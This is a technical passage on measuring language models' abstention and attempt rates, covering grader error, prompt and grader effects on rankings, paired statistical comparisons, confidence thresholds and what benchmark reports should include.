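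The SimpleQA Verified results table also has a "Hedged" column, which equals 100% minus the attempt rate. It is therefore the percentage of replies that give no answer, and it excludes hedged guesses that commit to an answer.

### What hedged guesses do to the rates

Suppose a model gives 100 replies, of which 50 are plain answers, 20 are hedged guesses and 30 are refusals. The attempt rate is 70% if hedged guesses count as attempts and 50% if they count as abstentions. If 14 of the 20 guesses are wrong, counting them as attempts also raises the error rate across all replies by 14 points.

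The other measures depend on the plain answers, of which 35 in the table are right and 15 are wrong. The last column shows a grader that counts a right guess as correct but a wrong one as an abstention.

| Measure | Hedged guesses are attempts | Hedged guesses are abstentions | Only right guesses are attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 70% | 50% | 56% |
| Accuracy | 41% | 35% | 41% |
| Error rate | 29% | 15% | 15% |
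| Accuracy given attempts | 59% | 70% | 73% |
| Net score | +12 | +20 | +26 |

The grader in the last column gives the model its best result on every measure except the attempt rate, and it would reward a model for hedging every answer. A grader can start to grade this way because it has the reference answer when it judges whether a reply is an attempt. SimpleQA's rule for approximate numbers is already close to this, since "around 100k" is not penalized when it is wrong.

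How to grade hedged guesses depends on what the tester wants to know. A user who reads "I'm not sure, but probably 1987" has a warning that a plain "1987" lacks, which is a reason to separate the two. But the user may still rely on the date, so counting the reply as a refusal would hide a possible error. A tester can avoid the choice by reporting hedged guesses as their own category, with the numbers right and wrong, so that readers can count them as either attempts or refusals.

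### How often graders make mistakes

SimpleQA reports a manual check of 300 replies, 100 with each label, that found two disagreements with its grader. The check shows how often each label was right, but it does not directly show what share of all real abstentions the grader recognised, because the replies were not sampled in proportion to how often each label occurs.

The grader looks less accurate in the same team's data check, where it marked 56 of a third annotator's 1,000 answers incorrect. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that 15 were right. The grader had rejected only about 1.6% of the right answers, but these made up more than a quarter of the apparent errors. A small grading error rate matters most for very accurate models, whose real errors are rare.

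Moon audited three graders more fully. Two were language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, both using a version of the SimpleQA template. The third was a string-matching rule that treats a reply as an abstention if the first sentence contains a phrase such as "I don't know", "not sure" or "abstain". It marks any other reply correct if it contains the reference answer or an accepted alternative, and incorrect if it doesn't.

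He labelled 300 replies by hand without seeing which model had written them or what the graders had decided. A copy of Claude labelled them separately and agreed with him on 97.3%. He then settled the eight disagreements. The table gives each grader's agreement with the final labels.

| Sample | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | String rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 random replies | 97.1% | 95.4% | 83.8% |
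| 60 replies on which Qwen3-30B and the string rule disagreed | 86.7% | 83.3% | 10.0% |

On the random replies, Qwen3-30B made seven mistakes and gpt-oss-20b made eleven. That difference is too small to show that either is better, and the 95% interval for Qwen3-30B's accuracy runs from about 94% to 99%. The string rule made 39 mistakes, so its lower score is not due to chance.

The random sample came from one kind of prompt, which stated a 75% threshold and had no reply-format line, so the figures may not hold for other prompts. A later audit covered 100 replies from Moon's training experiment, half of them chosen because they looked hard to grade. Qwen3-30B matched the final labels on 89% of these replies, and the string rule matched those labels on 52%.

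### Abstentions that the model does not declare

The string rule's main weakness is that it misses replies that fail to answer without saying so in the first sentence. A model may discuss the subject at length and never give the name, or reach the length limit before answering. Across Moon's twelve checkpoints under the same kind of prompt, 12.7% of replies were abstentions according to both Qwen3-30B and the string rule. Another 7.7% were abstentions only according to Qwen3-30B, and 1.6% only according to the string rule, which would include a reply such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was Weghorst".

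The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Abstention according to both | Only Qwen3-30B | Only the string rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, after preference training | 60.7% | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 55.9% | 14.3% | 6.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B, released version | 0.2% | 4.5% | 0.1% |

For the first model, the two graders give almost the same abstention rate, 70.5% and 72.5%, although they classify more than a fifth of the replies differently. For Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, the string rule misses nearly every abstention, so a tester using it alone would conclude that these two models almost always answer.

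The choice of grader also changes scores. Moon scored the released OLMo 3's replies to 1,000 questions under a rule that deducts 3 points for a wrong answer. He held the correctness of the answers fixed and changed only how he identified abstentions. The average score was −0.27 when Qwen3-30B identified abstentions and −0.54 when the string rule did. Many of the replies that only the string rule counted as answers did not answer the question, so they lost points as errors.

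Adding a line to the prompt that limits the reply to an answer or "I abstain" removes most of this problem. With that line, the two methods disagreed about abstention on only 0.4% of replies. A tester who needs a simple string rule can safely use one with this line, although the line itself greatly raises abstention.

#### Reasoning models and unfinished replies

The largest gap between graders in the audit was for RL-Zero General, a reasoning version of OLMo 3. Qwen3-30B classified 20% of its replies to 200 questions as abstentions, while the string rule classified 1% that way. RL-Zero General never marks where its reasoning ends, so the graders read the whole transcript instead of a final answer. Moon did not establish which figure was more accurate.

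Replies that reach the length limit are also hard to grade. OLMo 3 Think, another reasoning model, left 17% of its replies unfinished under the 75% threshold. It scored −0.43 when these counted as abstentions and −0.94 when they counted as wrong answers.

In an extreme case, a version of SmolLM3 from partway through training scored +0.16 under the same rule, higher than the score for declining every question. But 99% of its replies reached the length limit, and Moon attributes the score to counting these replies as abstentions. A shorter length limit could therefore raise a model's score while making the model less useful.

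### Changing the grader

There is little direct evidence on how replacing one language-model grader with another affects results. The best comes from Moon, who graded 3,297 replies with both Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b. The two graders agreed on whether a reply was an abstention for 97.5% of replies. Among the replies both classified as attempts, they agreed on correctness for 98.2%.

Even at this level of agreement, two graders can produce different attempt rates. If they disagree on 2.5% of replies, their rates can differ by up to 2.5 points, or not at all if the disagreements cancel out. Agreement on abstention also varied by model, from 95.3% for the released OLMo 3 to 99.6% for an early version of OLMo 2. Attempt rates may therefore differ most between graders for the models that are hardest to grade.

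Two published results suggest that the choice of grader matters little for a model that almost always answers. Wei and colleagues reported an F-score of 38.4% for GPT-4o on SimpleQA. Later results by Haas and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1 as the grader, imply the same score. The replies came from separate runs, so different errors could have cancelled out. GPT-4o also declined only 1% of the questions in the original test, which left few borderline refusals for graders to disagree about.

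#### Graders and their own model families

A grader might favour replies from its own developer's models, for example because it interprets their phrasing more easily. Many published setups would allow this bias. For SimpleQA, ChatGPT graded models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. For SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4.1 graded thirteen models, including itself. In the study by Yeh and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b graded five models, including itself.

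None of these arrangements is evidence of favouritism. Moon notes that his main grader belongs to the same Qwen family as three of his extra models, but his audit covered only the twelve checkpoints from other families, so the audit's high agreement rate can't show whether the grader treated Qwen models differently.

Testing for favouritism requires at least two graders and two families of models. Suppose a grader from family A gives model A 50% accuracy and model B 46%, while a grader from family B gives both models 48% for the same replies. The gap is 4 points with one grader and zero with the other. Hand labels are then needed to tell whether grader A scores model A too high, grader B scores model B too high, or both. On short factual questions, the reference answer leaves little room for favouritism, so any bias would probably be largest for hedged and partial replies.

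### Correcting for grader error

If a tester knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, the observed attempt rate can be corrected. Sensitivity is the share of real attempts that the grader labels as attempts. Specificity is the share of real abstentions that it labels as abstentions. The grader sees attempts from two sources, the real attempts it recognises and the abstentions it mistakes for attempts:

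observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed attempt rate of 0.61, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, the true rate is 0.51 / 0.85 = 0.60. The grader mislabelled 3% of all replies as abstentions and 4% as attempts, so the errors nearly cancelled out. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

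The grader's mistakes cancel out less well at other attempt rates. A model that attempts 20% of the questions appears to attempt 27%, and one that attempts 90% appears to attempt 86.5%. Even if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates for every model, cautious models will look less cautious than they are, and the measured gap between these two models will be 59.5 points instead of 70.

#### When the correction fails

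The correction is most misleading when the grader's error rates differ by model but the tester uses the same pair of rates for every model. Suppose models A and B both attempt 60% of the questions. Model A gives short replies, which the grader classifies with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99. Model B gives long replies, which the grader classifies with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70.

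| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True attempt rate | 60% | 60% |
| Observed attempt rate | 59.8% | 69.0% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 54.4% | 65.6% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 60% | 60% |

With the average error rates, 0.97 and 0.845, the false gap increases from about 9 points to 11. This is a realistic risk because, if Qwen3-30B's labels in Moon's data are taken as the truth, the string rule recognised about 80% of the released OLMo 3's abstentions and about 2% of Tulu 3's.

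The Tulu 3 case also shows why the formula can't reliably correct a poor grader's results. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is about 0.02, and dividing by this multiplies any error in the observed rate by about fifty. If sensitivity and specificity sum to exactly 1, the grader's labels carry no information about which replies are attempts, and the formula divides by zero.

The grader's error rates are also estimates. If a hand-labelled sample contains 30 abstentions and the grader recognises 27, its estimated specificity is 0.90, with a standard error of about 5.5 points. If the true specificity were 0.85, the corrected rate in the first example would be 57.5%; if it were 0.95, the corrected rate would be 62.2%. Error rates measured with one prompt may not apply to another, since adding a line that specifies the reply format removes almost all disagreement between graders.

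The formula also handles only two categories. A grader can confuse wrong answers with right ones as well as with abstentions, so correcting a measured error rate requires the grader's own error rates for all three labels.

A simpler method is to hand-label a random sample of the same model's replies, then correct the grader's result by the average of the hand labels minus the grader's labels. For example, a grader might count 61% of 1,000 replies as attempts. If it counts 122 attempts in a random sample of 200 of those replies and the tester counts 118, the correction is −2 points and the estimate is 59%. The method also works for error rates and net scores.

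The difference is uncertain too. If the 4-reply gap came from 10 disagreements, 7 in one direction and 3 in the other, the 95% interval around the −2 points is about 3 points either way, so the correction can't be distinguished from zero. Moon used this method with only 20 replies per checkpoint, and the scores moved from between −1.08 and −0.23 to between −1.14 and −0.38. All twelve checkpoints remained below the always-abstain baseline, so his conclusion didn't depend on the grader's mistakes.

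Neither method can settle a disagreement about definitions. If the person who labels the sample counts hedged guesses as abstentions, the correction will move the rate towards the value that definition gives, whatever the grader's template requires.

### Checking the grader

The tester should write down the labelling rules before reading any results. The rules need to cover hedged guesses, several candidates without a choice, partial answers, approximate numbers and unfinished replies. If a rule is hard to defend, the tester can calculate the result both ways. When Moon did this for replies that had reached the length limit, the released OLMo 3 scored −0.14 with all of them counted as abstentions and −0.48 with all of them counted as wrong, so its score was below zero either way.

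The next step is to hand-label a random sample of each model's replies without seeing the model's name or the grader's label. If the hand labels match the grader's on 95% of 200 replies, the margin of error is about 3 points either way. If they match on 19 of only 20 replies, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. The sample should include replies to every prompt in the test, or at least to the prompts that produce the longest and shortest replies. A second person should label some of the same replies, since disagreement between people shows which rules are unclear.

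Random samples contain few difficult replies, so the tester should also run a second grader and label extra replies where the two disagree. The second grader should come from a different developer, which also offers some protection against favouritism. The labels then need weighting because disagreements are overrepresented. Suppose the graders disagree on 60 of 1,000 replies. The tester labels all 60 and a random 100 of the other 940, and finds that the main grader was wrong on 8 of the 60 and 1 of the 100. One mistake in 100 scales up to 9.4 in 940, so the estimated total is 17.4 mistakes, or about 1.7% of all replies. Pooling the labels without weights would give 9 out of 160, or 5.6%.

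If no second grader is available, the tester can run the same grader several times at a high temperature, as Haas and colleagues did, and read the replies whose labels change. This misses replies that the grader consistently mislabels.

The tester should also keep the grader's version and settings fixed, and publish them with the full prompt. The version should be specific, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", because a provider can update the model behind a general name like "GPT-4.1". A grader with public weights is safer for a long-running benchmark, because the tester can keep a copy after the provider withdraws it. The tester should also save the raw replies, so that old models can be regraded if the grader has to change. Otherwise, a new model's higher attempt rate could come from the new grader.

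## Running a comparison that isolates each choice

A published attempt rate depends on the model's behaviour and on the tester's choice of prompt and grader. To separate these effects, a tester can use a crossed design, in which every model answers the same questions under every prompt and every grader labels every reply.

### Crossing models, prompts and graders

A practical version of this comparison has two benchmarks, four prompts and two graders. Moon used the wordings below. He wrote the permission line himself, and the stated rule and the forced-answer line follow the template of Kalai and colleagues. He placed each one after the question and used the same short system message throughout.

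| Prompt | Text after the question | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | None | Default behaviour |
| Permission line | "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'." | Response to an offered way to decline |
| Stated rule | "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%. Abstention is scored at 75% correct." | Response to a stated cost of errors |
| Forced answer | "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure. Abstention is scored as incorrect." | Knowledge, with little room for caution |

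With 500 questions from each benchmark, each model gives 4,000 replies. The tester saves the replies and sends each one to both graders, which takes 8,000 short grading calls per model. Because both graders read the same text, any difference between their labels comes from the graders.

The tester must run both benchmarks with the same prompts instead of their own, because otherwise changing the benchmark would also change the prompt. Tools, reasoning effort and the limit on reply length should also stay the same. The benchmarks still differ in topic and difficulty, so the tester should compare models within each one and then check whether the pattern is the same in both.

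Choosing the most effective prompt for each model would also spoil the comparison. Kumaran and colleagues, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), needed models that abstained to study how models decide. The prompt they used for GPT-4o hardly worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. They therefore had another model write 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. This suited their purpose, but any difference between the two models' abstention rates could come from the prompts as well as the models.

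Temperature can also change the attempt rate. Greedy decoding removes most random variation, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce that variation, because doing so can change the result. If a model would attempt each question in 60% of its samples, sampling gives an attempt rate near 60%, but greedy decoding could give 100% because it takes the more likely option every time. In one of Moon's checks, the released Tulu 3 8B abstained on 3% of 100 questions with greedy decoding and on 8% with sampling. A tester who wants to know how a model behaves in a product should use the product's temperature.

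### Level shifts and reordering

Changing the prompt can shift every model's attempt rate by the same amount, or it can shift some models' rates more than others. The invented attempt rates below show three possibilities for two models.

| Scenario | A, bare | A, permission line | B, bare | B, permission line | A's lead, bare | A's lead, permission line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal changes | 90% | 60% | 80% | 50% | +10 | +10 |
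| Slightly unequal changes | 90% | 60% | 80% | 55% | +10 | +5 |
| Very unequal changes | 90% | 40% | 80% | 65% | +10 | −25 |

If the permission line changes both models' results by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same. Any change in A's lead is an interaction between model and prompt. Only an interaction can reverse the models' order, but a small one may only narrow the gap. The same arithmetic applies when the columns are two graders instead of two prompts.

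When the changes are very unequal, the average attempt rate over the two prompts is 65% for A and 72.5% for B. These averages don't show that A attempts more questions than B under one prompt and far fewer under the other, so the tester should report each prompt separately.

In Moon's data, which of two models is more cautious depends on the prompt. Given only the question, the released OLMo 3 7B had an abstention rate 11 points higher than OLMo 2 7B's. With the line that limits the reply to an answer or "I abstain", its rate was 23 points lower than OLMo 2 7B's.

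Some interaction is unavoidable when attempt rates are near 0% or 100%. A forced-answer prompt can raise the attempt rate by at most 2 points for a model that already attempts 98% of questions, but by up to 82 points for one that attempts 18%.

#### Evidence on changing graders

Changing the grader often shifts models' scores but barely changes their ranking. *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research agents, had two language models grade the same 9,874 outputs as pass or fail. One passed 8,110 and the other 8,691, a gap of about 6 percentage points. On a subset of 20 tasks, the two graders' rankings of the seven models had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order. The benchmark has no human labels for these verdicts, so it is unclear which grader was more accurate.

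*Omni-Persona* (2026), a test of personalised assistants, also found that changing the grader affected scores on answerable questions more than it affected the ranking by a combined measure. However, the combined measure includes unanswerable questions, which a keyword rule scored regardless of the grader, and this probably helped keep the ranking stable.

Other studies found much larger changes in ranking. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five graders' verdicts with human votes on 4,000 contests between replies from nine systems. The reported correlations imply that, of the 36 possible pairs of systems, two graders ordered 2 differently from the human voters, two ordered 6 differently and one ordered 15 differently. The graders had to pick the better of two replies without a reference answer, which leaves more room for disagreement than grading short factual questions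 does.

With so few systems, even a large reordering does not prove that a grader favours some of them. For all five graders, agreement with human rankings was within the range that randomly placed mistakes would produce.

Rewording the grader's instructions can have the same effect as replacing the grader. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested paraphrases of grading prompts. When the task was to judge correct answers on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, the models' rank positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between paraphrases, though agreement with human graders hardly changed. With the study's 100 replies per task in each of three rounds, a few changed verdicts can swap two models with similar scores.

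#### When more questions do not help

If models respond differently to each wording, adding questions to a benchmark measures each wording's result more precisely but doesn't show which result is typical. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) quantified this for a different measurement, a score taken from a model's internal activity that is meant to show whether the model recognises a test. In four Qwen models, the variation in how each model responded to each prompt was 13.4 times the variation in how each responded to each question. The reliability of the comparison between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, would reach only 0.021 with unlimited questions but 0.541 with unlimited prompts.

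Those figures may not apply to attempt rates, but the reasoning does. If two versions of a permission line give different rankings, a tester should add more versions before adding questions.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends averaging over wordings only when they all measure the same thing, with the same task and answer format. By that rule, results can be averaged over three versions of a line permitting the model to abstain, but not over a permission line and a forced-answer prompt, because those call for different behaviour.

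### Calculating the uncertainty of a difference

Suppose one model answers the same 500 questions under prompts A and B.

| | Attempted under B | Not attempted under B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted under A | 300 | 60 |
| Not attempted under A | 20 | 120 |

The attempt rates are 72% and 64%, so the difference is 8 points. To find its uncertainty, the tester gives each question a value of +1 if the model attempted it only under A, −1 if only under B, and 0 otherwise. The mean is (60 − 20) / 500 = 0.08. The variance is the average of the squared values minus the square of the mean:

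80/500 − 0.08² = 0.1536

The standard error is √(0.1536/500) = 0.0175, or about 1.75 points. The 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 1.75, or roughly 4.6 to 11.4 points.

This is a paired calculation, which Miller recommends whenever two models answer the same questions. It works equally well for two prompts or two graders. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 2.9 points and an interval of 2.2 to 13.8. The paired interval is narrower because the model makes the same decision under both prompts on most questions, which an unpaired calculation doesn't take into account.

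McNemar's test uses the same 80 questions to check whether the difference could be due to chance. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which applies the test to two ways of scoring the same items, gives the formula as (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c). Here b is 60 and c is 20, so the result is 39²/80, or about 19, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

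An interaction is harder to measure than a single prompt effect because it is a difference between two differences. Suppose a second model attempts 30 questions only under A and 20 only under B, a change of 2 points with a standard error of 1.4. The first model's change is 6 points larger. If the two models' changes are uncorrelated across questions, the standard error of that gap is √(1.75² + 1.4²), or about 2.25 points, and the 95% interval is 1.6 to 10.4. The tester can avoid this assumption by subtracting the second model's change from the first model's on each question and calculating the standard error from the spread of those differences.

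#### Related questions and many comparisons

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same person are not independent, because a model with little information about that person may decline all of them. Miller addresses this with a clustered standard error, which treats related questions as a group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

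Running many comparisons also produces false alarms. Five models form ten pairs, so comparing every pair under four prompts takes forty tests. If no real differences existed, about two of the forty would still come out significant at the 5% level. Moon used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a test fails. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead proposes fitting a single statistical model to all the scores at once, and shows that the paired test for two models is a special case of it.

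#### What the interval covers

In 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a guide to statistical models for benchmarks. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers the federal government, the guide distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions).

The interval of 4.6 to 11.4 points assumes the 500 questions are a random sample from the larger pool the tester wants to measure. If the tester cares only about those 500 questions and uses greedy decoding, the 8-point difference has almost no sampling error.

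Neither reading accounts for other wordings or graders. In two applications, safety and political ideology, Messing found that standard errors ignoring these choices were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. The problem worsens as a benchmark grows, because the interval narrows around a result that still depends on one prompt and one grader.

### Comparing models at the same attempt rate

Accuracy given attempts tends to favour a model that answers only its easiest questions. To compare models fairly on this measure, the tester can choose the share of questions each model answers:

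1. Run the forced-answer prompt, so that every question has an answer.
2. Obtain a confidence score for each answer.
3. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
4. Calculate accuracy for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, and plot it against the share answered.

The usual plot shows the error rate among the answers a model keeps at each attempt rate, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls it a risk-coverage curve. The curve lets readers compare two models at any shared attempt rate.

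In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same accuracy across all answers, 92.7% and 92.4%. On the 30% of answers each was most confident about, accuracy was 98.7% and 96.8%. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong most often when it was most confident, with accuracy falling from 85.3% on all answers to 55.1% on its most confident 30% and 11.3% on its most confident 10%.

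Applying one confidence cutoff to every model is not the same as matching the share they answer, since a cutoff of 80% may keep most of one model's answers and few of another's. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) makes this point about languages. When it kept the most confident half of GPT-6 Luna's answers on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, 8% of those in English and 29% of those in Urdu were wrong.

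#### What matching removes and what it leaves

The matched comparison removes the effects of the abstention instruction and each model's willingness to decline. A model that rarely says "I don't know" no longer looks worse for that reason alone. The comparison still depends on several choices, most importantly the confidence signal.

Moon used two signals, the model's stated confidence and P(True). To get P(True), he asked the model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct, read the probabilities of the two reply letters, and averaged over both orders of the options. Testers cannot access those probabilities for many commercial models, so they often have to use stated confidence.

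The better signal can vary by benchmark. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared a self-check with scores based on the probability of the answer's text. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, replacing the average log-probability with the self-check reduced Qwen-1.5B's error rate on its most confident half of answers from 46.2% to 32.1%. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, Qwen-7B's error rate at an 80% attempt rate was 39.5% with the self-check and 37.5% with the total log-probability. The tester's choice of signal can therefore move a model up or down a ranking at matched attempt rates.

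Coarse confidence signals also produce ties. In Moon's study, versions of SmolLM3 gave a confidence of exactly 75% for between 32% and 75% of the questions. Tied answers can't be ranked against each other, so the tester should add them all at once and accept a gap in the curve, as *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* does.

The forced answers also need checking, because a model may still decline some questions or answer differently than it would have without the instruction. The choice of grader also affects the comparison. Moon counted how many more correct answers his models lost by abstaining under the stated rule than by declining the same number of questions with the lowest P(True). On the four checkpoints he could score with both graders, the difference was about 10 correct answers per 100 abstentions when a language model graded the replies and about 30 when a string-matching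 rule did.

Matching compares models' knowledge and how well a signal ranks their answers, but it ignores the models' own decisions about whether to answer. Those decisions affect what a user receives, so matching cannot replace the runs that use a bare question or a permission line.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

The same confidence scores can decide which answers a user sees. The tester makes the model answer every question, estimates each answer's chance of being right, and shows only those with an estimate above the threshold set by the scoring rule. The share of questions answered then can't rise as the threshold rises, as it can with many models that decide for themselves when to answer.

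In the RiskEval study, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this with stated confidence. They tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, with penalties of at least 10 points for a wrong answer. The outside threshold improved every model's score, but all ten still scored below the always-abstain baseline. GPT-5-nano came closest, at −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, up from −0.688 when it decided for itself whether to answer. The remaining losses are unsurprising, since most of the models were far more confident than their accuracy justified.

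Moon first corrected for overconfidence with isotonic regression, which converts raw scores to probabilities so that a higher score never gets a lower probability. He fitted the conversion on four-fifths of the graded questions, applied it to the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every question had an estimate that did not use its own grade.

The table compares this method with the models' own decisions when the prompt contained the reply-format line. The figures are averages over his twelve checkpoints on 500 questions, and the last column uses the scale on which an abstention earns t.

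| Threshold t | Answered, outside threshold | Accuracy of those answers | Answered, reply-format line | Accuracy of those answers | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% | 7% | 82% | +0.067 |
| 75% | 17% | 82% | 9% | 84% | +0.004 |
| 90% | 4% | 89% | 8% | 81% | +0.006 |

On this scale, the score above the always-abstain baseline equals the attempt rate times accuracy minus the threshold, or attempt rate × (accuracy − threshold). *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same identity. At 50%, the outside threshold gains about 0.46 × 0.21, or 0.10, and the reply-format line about 0.07 × 0.32, or 0.02. The outside threshold gains more because it answers many more questions, though less accurately. A perfect selector that answered exactly the questions the model got right would have gained 0.24.

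At 75%, the interval for the difference includes zero. At 90%, it barely excludes zero, and Moon notes that changing the grades of about three replies per checkpoint would erase the advantage.

His method also needed graded questions similar to the ones it would be applied to. When he fitted the curve on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the 75% threshold let through 29% of answers and scored 0.066 below the always-abstain baseline, which implies that only about 52% of those answers were correct. When he fitted it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the threshold let through 11% and scored 0.015 above the baseline. The curve never changes the ranking of the answers, so these failures come from where the cutoff fell. A matched comparison would avoid this problem because it uses only the ranking.

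A cutoff on raw P(True) also scored below the baseline at the 75% threshold. The number of graded questions used to fit the curve affects the score too. For the released OLMo 3 7B at the same threshold, a curve fitted on 100 questions scored −0.042 on the penalty scale, where always abstaining scores 0. Curves fitted on 200 and 2,540 questions scored +0.023 and +0.036. With fewer than about 200 graded questions, the outside threshold probably won't be reliable.

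### What to report

In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited public comments on a draft guide until the end of March 2026, the agency observed that consistent practices for evaluating AI are only beginning to emerge. For attempt rates, a report should include at least the following:

- **Prompts**: the exact system message and all text around the question, for every condition.
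- **Settings**: the model version, the date, the temperature, the reasoning effort, the limit on reply length and the number of samples per question.
- **Tools**: whether the model could search or read documents, and any text the tester placed in the prompt.
- **Grader**: the exact version, its settings and its full prompt, plus the results of any hand check.
- **Grading rule**: how the grader treats hedged guesses, partial answers and unfinished replies.
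- **Counts**: the numbers of correct, wrong and abstaining replies for each combination of model, prompt, benchmark and grader.

The three counts let a reader calculate every measure, whichever denominator the report uses, but they are not enough for a paired interval. A reader who knows only that the attempt rates were 72% and 64% can't tell whether the model changed its decision on 40 questions or on 200. Publishing the label for each question under each prompt solves this and lets others test new scoring rules without running the models again.

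### A version for a small budget

A tester who cannot collect 4,000 replies per model can use 200 questions from one benchmark and three prompts: the bare question, the forced answer and the prompt closest to the intended use. That takes 600 replies per model. If the model changed its decisions as often as in the worked example, an 8-point difference would have a standard error of 2.8 points and an interval of about 2.6 to 13.4. A 4-point difference would usually be too small to detect.

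The second grader can then label a random quarter of the replies. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, did this with 130 of its cases. Two other graders ranked its eleven models in almost the same order as the original grader, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.97. If the graders' rankings differ on the sample, the tester can send the remaining saved replies to the second grader.

Repeated samples of the same question are usually the best thing to cut. Messing compared ways to use a fixed number of calls on MMLU and found that asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of spreading the calls over more questions and, later, more wordings. On a safety benchmark, where results varied more between graders than between prompts, three wordings and three graders cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single setup. The largest design he considered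 cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%.

Messing suggests a small pilot to find out which choice matters most before spending the rest of the budget. A pilot is less suitable for picking the best prompt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that prompt rankings were unstable on small sets of questions, so the wording that ranks first on 50 questions may not rank first on 500. The tester should settle on the wordings before the pilot and use it only to decide where the extra replies should go.

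## Whether benchmarks disagree because their setups differ

Published benchmarks can give conflicting results for the same model. In *KGHaluBench*, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b declined 39% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.1 declined 37%. In *AA-Omniscience*, Opus 4.1 had one of the lowest hallucination rates of 36 models, while gpt-oss-120b's high rate gave it a poor overall score. The two benchmarks use different questions, prompts, graders and reasoning settings, any of which could explain the conflict.

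The claim here is that benchmarks would disagree less about which models abstain or err most if they all used the same prompt, scoring rule and grader. Even a small reduction in disagreement would make this true. Readers of published rates need to know how much of the disagreement would disappear, and whether that includes the disagreement they care about.

### What the claim predicts

Two benchmarks disagree in level when models generally abstain more on one than on the other. They disagree in order when they rank the models differently, and in gap when the difference between two models' abstention rates is larger on one benchmark than on the other.

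If benchmarks rank models differently because their setups differ, then changing the setup must be able to change the ranking even when the questions stay the same. Evidence that it can would not be enough to prove this explanation, because the setups of real benchmarks may not differ in the ways that reorder models.

A more direct test of the claim is to give several benchmarks the same setup, which should bring their results closer together if the claim is right. In the invented example below, model A abstains more often than model B, and the tester reruns both benchmarks with the same setup.

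| Setup | A's lead on benchmark X | A's lead on benchmark Y | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark's own | 30 points | 5 points | 25 points |
| X's setup on both | 30 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| Y's setup on both | 12 points | 5 points | 7 points |

Using X's setup for both benchmarks removes 15 points of the 25-point gap, or 60%. Using Y's setup for both removes 18 points, or 72%. The share of the gap that setup explains therefore depends on which common setup the tester chooses. The remaining points come from the questions and chance.

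Two benchmarks can agree about abstention simply because they share a prompt that discourages it. Epoch AI's instruction to guess cut the average abstention rate to under 1%, so two benchmarks that both used it would have almost the same abstention rate, whatever their questions. Testing whether benchmarks agree under a common setup therefore requires a prompt that leaves models free to abstain. Otherwise the tester has to compare error rates, which equal 100% minus accuracy when models answer every question and so reflect only knowledge.

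### Fixed questions, different setups

Moon's abstention table is the cleanest test of the reordering prediction because it covers 12 open models on the same 500 questions with the same grader. Adding the reply-format line, with no scoring rule, raised abstention from 1% to 81% for OLMo 2 7B but only from 2% to 23% for Tulu 3 8B, so the gap between them grew from 1 point to 58.

Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the ordering on the bare question and the ordering with the added line is 0.12, where 0 would mean the two orderings are unrelated. This uses Moon's rounded percentages and gives tied models their average rank. Of the 61 pairs of models with different rates on the bare question, 26 changed places when the line was added.

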